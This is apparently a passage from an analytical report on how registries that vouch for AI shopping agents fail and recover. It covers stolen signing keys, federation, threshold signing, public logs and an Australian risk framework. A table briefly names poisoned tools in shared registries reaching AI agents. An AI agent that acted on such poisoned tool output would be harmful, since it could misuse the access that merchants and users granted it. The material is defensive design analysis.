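These powers would help before a failure. For example, an inspector might have asked why Microsoft was still accepting a signing key from 2016. The powers would help much less after a failure, because neither regime lets an authority take over a supplier and run it. Ordering banks to leave a supplier would cut off honest users along with dishonest ones, as happens when browser makers reject a certificate authority. A registry used mainly by shops would probably fall outside both regimes unless banks also came to depend on it.

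### A stolen key on a Friday evening

Preparation would matter most in the first few hours of a failure. A hypothetical registry lists a million agents, issues credentials that last 24 hours and serves 10,000 merchants. It has a successor with a standby key, and merchants' software already holds the matching public key. Any three of five independent keyholders can approve a switch to the successor. One Friday evening, a merchant asks about a strange purchase.

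| Time | What happens | What has to be ready |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 18:00 | Staff find that the agent's credential has a valid signature, but the registry has no record of issuing it | A complete record of every credential issued |
| 19:00 | Staff find a second forgery and warn the successor, the keyholders and the merchants | A contact list and a duty to report at once |
| 20:00 | Three keyholders withdraw the old key and activate the standby, and software at 9,000 merchants picks up the change within minutes | Keyholders who answer the phone on a Friday night |
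| 20:00 to 22:30 | Agents cannot use the registry's credentials at those merchants while the successor loads the enrolment records onto clean machines | A copy of the records from before the theft |
| 22:30 | The successor starts issuing new credentials, at 100,000 an hour | Agents' own private keys, which the thief does not have |
| Saturday 08:00 | About 940,000 agents are working again | Enough computing capacity |
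| Saturday 20:00 | The last 1,000 merchants, which check for changes once a day, have rejected the old key | A limit on how long merchants can go without checking |
| Monday 09:00 | Merchants start to claim for fraudulent purchases | A compensation fund and someone to judge the claims |

The other 60,000 agents have to wait longer because they enrolled after the last copy of the records that investigators trust. That copy is 30 days old, and the registry had been enrolling 2,000 agents a day since then. Some of those agents could be the thief's, so staff have to recheck them all. If they can recheck 5,000 a day, the last honest agent gets back in after 12 days. Paying for twice as many staff would halve the wait.

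Suppose the thief steals $50,000 an hour while every merchant accepts the old key. The thief takes $100,000 in the two hours before the switch. The 1,000 slower merchants, a tenth of the total, accept the old key for another 12 hours on average and lose $60,000. If the operator had waited until Monday at 09:00 to withdraw the key, the thief would have taken $3.15 million in the 63 hours before the switch.

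But switching immediately is not always right, because the first alarm might be a mistake. Suppose the thief would take $50,000 an hour, an unnecessary switch would cost honest users $200,000 in lost business, and one more hour of investigation would settle whether the theft is real. If *p* is the chance that it is, waiting costs *p* × $50,000 on average and switching now costs (1 − *p*) × $200,000, so switching is better when *p* is above 80%. Staff might put the chance at 50% after the first strange credential and keep investigating, then raise it to 95% after the second and call the keyholders. If the thief could take $200,000 an hour, the threshold would fall to 50%.

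Without the standby key, a quick decision would help much less. The registry could still withdraw the stolen key at 20:00, but merchants would have to obtain and verify a new public key while the thief had a strong motive to send them a false one. If 2,000 merchants did this each day, the last would finish on Wednesday evening. Until it had verified the new key, each merchant would have to turn the registry's agents away or admit them unchecked.

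The registry also has to deal with purchases from before Friday. Merchants can send it the credentials they accepted, and it can compare them with its issuing records to find the forgeries. This works only if nobody has altered those records, as happened with DigiNotar's logs. If the records were unreliable, the fund would have to either pay some claims that might be false or turn away some real victims.

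## Whether several services are safer than one

A prepared successor limits the damage after a registry fails. Merchants could also spread their trust over several registries from the start, so that one failure doesn't stop every purchase. Whether this makes them safer depends on how they combine the registries' answers. If a shop admits an agent that any one registry approves, it can keep selling to agents when another registry fails, but an attacker needs to deceive only one registry to get a malicious agent admitted.

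### Four designs

The table compares four ways of arranging registries. Its entries are inferences from published designs.

| Design | Who a merchant has to trust | What fails together |
|---|---|---|
| One central registry | Its operator | Every agent and every merchant |
| Several competing registries | Each registry the merchant accepts | One registry's agents, unless the registries share software or hosting |
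| A federation whose members recognise each other's credentials | Its own registry and all the members that registry recognises | One member's agents, if members can vouch only for their own |
| A shared ledger | The program that keeps the list, anyone who can change it, and the people who supply the entries | Everyone who uses that ledger |

A system with many registries can still be centrally controlled. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network of registries under a single Agent Root, which admits registries and announces when one has lost its trusted status. An agent's name ends with the name of its registry, so the agent at abc.com becomes abc.com.atiagent.cn. If the root dropped that registry, the agent would need a new registry and a new name. The prototype handled more than 19,000 registrations a second,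 but that speed would not protect merchants if someone captured the root.

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) simulate a federation with no root. Each of eight organisations signs certificates for its own agents and exchanges public keys with the other seven. This takes 28 exchanges, but 1,000 members would need 499,500, so a large federation would probably appoint someone to keep a list of members. Whoever kept the list could add a false member or drop an honest one.

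A shared ledger has no operator's signing key to steal, and anyone can keep a copy. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, points out that putting a claim on a blockchain does not make it accurate. Fake ratings on ERC-8004, for example, are cheap to create. The survey adds that practical fixes for reputation systems often bring trusted authorities back.

The most direct comparison of agent registries comes from Singh and colleagues, in August 2025. They assessed five registries on security, authentication, scalability and ease of maintenance, using qualitative descriptions of how each was meant to work. They took no measurements and did not test what happens when part of a registry fails. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID was barely assessed because they lacked technical documentation. They concluded that central registries create single points of failure and that decentralised ones are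 more sustainable. That may be right, but their own teams were building two of the decentralised systems, NANDA and AGNTCY.

AGNTCY computes a record's name from its contents, so an altered copy gets a different name. Any server can therefore safely supply the original, which is good protection against an outage. But AGNTCY relies on a signing service called Sigstore to prove who wrote the record, and critics consider Sigstore partly centralised. NANDA's credentials often last less than five minutes, so an issuer outage as long as AWS's 88-minute disruption would lock out every agent that depended on that issuer.

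### Fifty issuers, or two out of three

Adding issuers can increase the risk of forgery. Suppose merchants accept a credential from any of 50 registries, any registry can vouch for any agent, and each has a 1% chance a year of a compromise. If these events are independent, the chance that at least one registry is compromised is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

If any of 50 registries can vouch for any agent, a thief needs to compromise only one registry to impersonate any agent. If each registry can vouch only for its own agents, just as France can issue only French passports, the thief can impersonate only the agents of the compromised registry.

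| Arrangement | Chance of at least one compromise in a year | Agents a thief could impersonate after one compromise | Average share of agents exposed in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One registry | 1% | All | 1% |
| 50 registries, each able to vouch for any agent | 39% | All | 39% |
| 50 equal registries, each limited to its own agents | 39% | 2% | 1% |

The limit leaves average exposure the same as with one registry, but it prevents a single theft from exposing everyone. Nguyen and Husain tested the limit in a simulation by having one organisation's authority sign a certificate for another organisation's agent. With the limit, the attack failed in every trial. Without it, the attack failed in 75% of trials, because the AI models happened to refuse the request.

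The experiment shows that the check works when software applies it, but not how a federation of real companies would behave. The simulation ran in one process, the attacks involved only two of the eight organisations, and there was no system for distributing revocations. Once organisations had revoked a hacked partner, they stopped 93% of its attacks, but a real federation would first have to discover the hack and tell its members.

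Merchants can also require several registries to agree. If two of three must approve an agent, a thief has to compromise at least two. With the same 1% risk for each, the chance is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%.

The next table compares this rule with the alternatives, under the added assumption that each registry is offline 1% of the time. That rate is high, but it makes the differences easy to see.

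| Who must approve an agent | Chance that a thief can forge approval in a year | Time when honest agents can't get approval |
|---|---|---|
| A single registry | 1% | 88 hours a year |
| Any one of three | 3% | 32 seconds a year |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 2.6 hours a year |
| All three | 0.0001% | 260 hours a year |

Accepting a credential confirmed by any one of three registries nearly eliminates outages but triples the risk of forgery. Requiring all three to confirm it has the opposite effect. Requiring two of the three lowers both risks compared with using a single registry.

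Wrongful exclusion follows the same pattern as an outage. Any one of the three services can shut out an honest agent if all of them must approve it, but if one approval is enough, the agent is shut out only if all three refuse it.

Using three registries takes more work than using one, but not a prohibitive amount. In the earlier example of 500 developers and 1,000 merchants, three registries would need 4,500 enrolments and connections. That is three times as many as one registry would need, but still far fewer than the number of checks that could be needed if merchants vetted developers separately.

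### When the services share a weakness

The 0.03% figure holds only if the three registries fail independently. But they might run the same signing software, rent servers from the same cloud company or give the same contractor access to their systems. The next table keeps each registry's total risk at 1% but varies how much of it comes from causes all three share.

| Part of each registry's risk that is shared | Chance that at least two are compromised |
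|---|---|
| None | 0.03% |
| One tenth | 0.12% |
| Half | 0.51% |
| All | 1% |

A forged approval is four times as likely if the three registries share just a tenth of their risk as it is if they share none, and if they share all of it, three registries are no safer than one.

Sharing software has the opposite effect when any one of 50 registries can vouch for any agent. If all 50 ran the same software and attackers could get in only through that software, the chance that at least one registry would be compromised would drop from 39% to 1%. But all 50 would be compromised together, leaving merchants with no sound registry.

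Secure hardware can be a shared weakness too. In 2017, researchers found that a code library in Infineon's security chips generated some key pairs in which an attacker could work out the private key from the public key. Many companies' products contained the chips, and Estonia suspended the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards. Three registries that keep their keys in separate buildings could still share a flaw like this if they use the same chip.

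Ledgers can also depend on common software and hosting. In November 2020, a bug in older versions of Geth, the most widely used program for running Ethereum, left some computers following a different version of the ledger from the rest. Infura, which many applications used to reach Ethereum, was running an affected version and went down, and some exchanges paused withdrawals. Thousands of other computers still had the correct ledger, but that was little help to applications that reached it only through Infura.

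Registries that use AI models to vet applicants may also make the same mistakes as one another. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A false story that fooled one registry's model would have a good chance of fooling another's.

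Merchants can ask each registry which cloud, signing hardware and vetting software it uses, and choose registries whose answers differ. The answers will probably be incomplete, since a registry may not know what its own suppliers depend on. Several identity providers went down with Cloudflare in November 2025, and their customers may not have known that the providers all relied on it.

### How public logs exposed false certificates

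Almost any certificate authority has long been able to vouch for any site on the web, so each additional authority gives attackers another target. Google could not protect itself by choosing a careful authority, because DigiNotar could produce a working certificate for Google's sites without Google's involvement. Site owners can now publish records naming the authorities they allow, but an intruder who controls an authority can skip the check of those records.

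After the DigiNotar attack, Google engineers developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that makes such certificates visible. It works in five steps:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a version of it to several logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the entry soon, typically within a day.
3. The authority includes the timestamps with the certificate.
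4. The browser rejects the certificate if it lacks enough timestamps from logs the browser trusts.
5. Site owners, or companies they hire, search the logs for certificates they did not request.

A log computes a short fingerprint of each entry, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this until a single fingerprint covers the whole log. Changing or deleting any entry changes the final fingerprint, so the operator can't later remove an embarrassing entry unnoticed. To prove that a log of a million entries contains a particular certificate, the operator needs to supply only about 20 fingerprints. A second kind of proof shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's. A dishonest operator could still show different versions of the log to different people, so observers need to compare what they receive.

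In September 2015, the logs showed that Symantec's Thawte brand had issued an unauthorised certificate for google.com during testing. Google then required Symantec to log all its certificates, and in 2018 Chrome extended the requirement to new certificates from every authority.

The logs help only if someone reads them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority called Fina issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public service that Cloudflare runs. The certificates were in public logs, but Cloudflare did not learn of them until September 2025. Cloudflare runs a log and offers customers alerts about new certificates, but its alerts did not catch these. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates. Chrome and Firefox did not trust Fina, but Microsoft did.

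Courtney and colleagues use the same two kinds of proof for Agent Name Service, but they let each relying party choose among three levels of checking, and only the highest includes the log. A merchant that chose a lower level would accept an unlogged certificate. They also warn that if someone compromises the key that signs the log's checkpoints, every record in the log becomes untrustworthy. Several independent logs would reduce that danger, as they do on the web.

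An enrolment log would also miss some forgeries. Suppose a registry logs each agent once and then signs a new access token for it every hour. A thief with the token-signing key could impersonate a listed agent without adding anything to the log. Logging every token would catch this, but a million agents would generate 24 million entries a day, and a public log could reveal how businesses use their agents.

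### Signing without a complete key

Public logs reveal a false certificate after an authority has signed it. Threshold signing makes a key harder to steal, because several parties each hold only a share of it.

A simple way to divide a secret uses a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7. Someone draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives three holders the points where *x* is 1, 2 and 3. Their shares are 10, 13 and 16. Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret, but one point doesn't narrow down the secret, because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around like a clock.

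If two holders combine their shares to recover the key, a thief could steal it at that moment. Threshold signing avoids this by letting them sign without recovering the key. The first two holders could recover the secret as 2 × 10 − 13 = 7. Suppose that signing a message means multiplying the secret by a number computed from the message, here 5. The first holder calculates 2 × 10 × 5 = 100 and the second calculates −13 × 5 = −65. These add up to 35, the same as 7 × 5, but neither holder has calculated 7. Actual schemes add random numbers so that the partial results don't reveal the shares.

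Merchants would see one ordinary signature and would need no new software. As with the two-of-three rule, a thief would need two shares, and the registry could keep signing if one holder went offline. Holders can replace their shares regularly without changing the key. With the new line *y* = 7 + 5*x*, for example, the shares become 12, 17 and 22. A thief who stole the first holder's old share, 10, and later the second holder's new share, 17, would calculate 2 × 10 − 17 = 3 instead of the key, 7.

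Threshold signing does not protect against bad vetting if the holders sign whatever the registry sends them. An intruder in the enrolment system could get a valid credential without stealing any key shares. To prevent this, the holders would need to check applications themselves, which is slower and more expensive. Three departments of one company would also be poor holders, because one court order or one dishonest executive could reach all of them.

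### Splitting and linking clearing houses

Finance has tried both separate hubs and linked ones. When several central counterparties (CCPs) clear the same type of contract, firms can offset fewer of their positions against each other. Suppose a dealer has bought $100 million of a contract at one CCP and sold $90 million at another, and each charges 5% initial margin. The dealer posts $9.5 million. If both positions were at one CCP, it would post $0.5 million, which is 5% of the $10 million difference. In Duffie and Zhu's model, a dealer's expected exposure to CCPs is 41% higher when it clears two equally risky classes of contracts at separate CCPs than when it clears both at one.

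CCPs can recover some of this netting by linking up, as several European clearing houses for shares have done. A firm can then clear everything at one CCP even when the other side of a trade uses another. But a link can also spread losses from one CCP to the other. Suppose the airline from the earlier example clears at CCP 1 and the fuel seller at CCP 2. CCP 1 sells fuel to the airline and buys it from CCP 2, which buys it from the seller. If the seller defaults and CCP 2 runs out of money, CCP 1 must still supply fuel worth $1,000 a tonne for $800. Its members could have to pay for the default of a firm that CCP 1 never vetted.

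Linked CCPs therefore collect margin from each other. That collateral, which often comes from their members, offsets part of the saving. Each CCP also has to keep judging how well the other manages its risks.

When registries recognise each other's credentials, they create a similar link, usually without any margin. If registry A accepts agents from B, and B accepts agents from C, a fraudster can enrol wherever vetting is weakest and reach A's merchants. Registry A could limit this risk by accepting only the agents that B has vetted itself. It could also require B to post a bond against fraud by B's agents, which would give B a reason to vet them carefully.

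Splitting a registry among several services does less harm than splitting clearing, because credentials don't offset each other and so there is no netting to lose. But it can split an agent's history. If one registry records 60 of an agent's good purchases and another records 40, a merchant that checks one registry sees only part of the agent's record. Sharing records between the registries would solve this, but false reports could then spread from one to the other.

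Federation between agent registries is still mostly an idea. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds that nobody has yet combined the existing technical parts into a workable specification. Unsettled questions include which issuers each organisation should trust and who keeps the audit records. Clearing houses have to settle such questions in contracts before they open a link.

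### Australia's framework for shared infrastructure

The Australian framework by Reid and colleagues, published in August 2026, covers agents that interact across organisations. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned it from the Gradient Institute, a research organisation. The framework sorts deployments into three tiers: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations share rules, or agents interact in an open environment with no common authority. With each successive tier, an organisation can apply fewer controls on its own.

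Five of the failures it lists bear directly on trust services.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Main controls proposed | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken attribution | Nobody can join two organisations' records to trace what an agent did | Shared identities, a tamper-evident log and signed records | The organisations that share the rules |
| No issuing authority | Many agents carry no identity that others can check | Voluntary identity standards and public services to support them | Each organisation, plus an issuer that does not yet exist |
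| Sybil attack | One agent poses as many | A link from each agent to a verified person, and detection of suspicious clusters | Builders of public infrastructure |
| Infection through shared infrastructure | A poisoned tool in a public registry reaches unconnected agents | Signed tools, and treating their output as untrusted | Tool publishers, registries and each organisation |
| Capture of shared infrastructure | A few agents gain lasting influence over something like a reputation system | Ceilings, redistribution or a reset | Whoever runs the infrastructure |

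The framework also advises organisations to limit how much their agents can risk when dealing with strangers and to monitor the identity services they use for incidents. These are the most practical suggestions, because a company can follow them without waiting for anyone else.

The evidence varies a lot between failures, and only some have been documented in real cases. Reid and colleagues rely on published research, much of it simulations, and on conversations with people in industry. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 human owners. This shows how easy it is to create extra identities, though not that all the owners were cheating. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet observed capture at scale. They offer their controls as options and do not report tests of how well the controls work together.

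The framework recognises that attackers can target identity services, but the failures it lists for shared or open settings don't include an ordinary outage at an identity provider or the theft of its signing key. It uses "capture" mainly to mean agents gaining influence, so it offers little against an owner who raises fees or a government that orders an exclusion. It treats shared identity services chiefly as something the world needs more of.

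The proposed model for the missing issuer is Let's Encrypt, which became almost universal by giving away website certificates. An equivalent for agents would help small developers, but it would also become a very large single issuer and would have the same difficulty revoking faulty credentials that Let's Encrypt had in 2020. It would be sensible to fund a second free issuer at the same time.

The framework is not government policy. Reid and colleagues state that it makes no policy recommendations, and according to its disclaimer, publication does not commit the Commonwealth to any action.

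### Matching the design to the danger

No arrangement is best against every danger, and some protections work against each other.

| Danger | What helps most | What it can make worse |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | Accepting any one of several registries that don't share hosting | Forgery, because a thief has more keys to choose from |
| Stolen signing key | Threshold signing, or approval from two of three registries | Outages, if too many parties have to agree |
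| False credentials from a careless or hacked issuer | Limiting each issuer to its own agents, with a public log | Lock-in, if an agent can't easily move to another issuer |
| Trust that is too costly to withdraw | Enrolling important agents with at least two registries | Cost, and the number of registries merchants have to watch |
| Wrong scores | Taking the middle score from three scorers with different data | Accuracy for new agents, since each scorer sees fewer purchases |
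| Capture | Registries with different owners in different countries | Vetting standards, if rejected fraudsters can find a laxer registry |

A central registry is a reasonable choice when purchases are small and its operator is much better at security than the alternatives. A shared ledger works well for records that many people need to read and nobody should be able to erase, such as a log of enrolments, but it is a poor way to decide whether those records are true.

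Withdrawing trust needs a different rule from granting it. If two of three registries must agree to stop a hijacked agent, the hijacker has more time to use it. But if any one registry can permanently remove an agent, whoever controls that registry can use it to shut out competitors. One registry could therefore be allowed to suspend an agent for a day, while permanent removal would require two.

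Merchants can also set a stricter rule for larger purchases. A shop that uses three registries could accept approval from any one of them for orders up to $100 and require two for anything larger. During an outage at two registries, shoppers could still buy an $80 headset. A thief who had stolen one registry's key could place small orders but could not buy a $3,000 laptop.

For now, few merchants could apply such a rule. Otsuka and colleagues found that the products on sale use incompatible credential formats and different roots of trust, so a merchant would have to build and maintain a separate connection to each registry.
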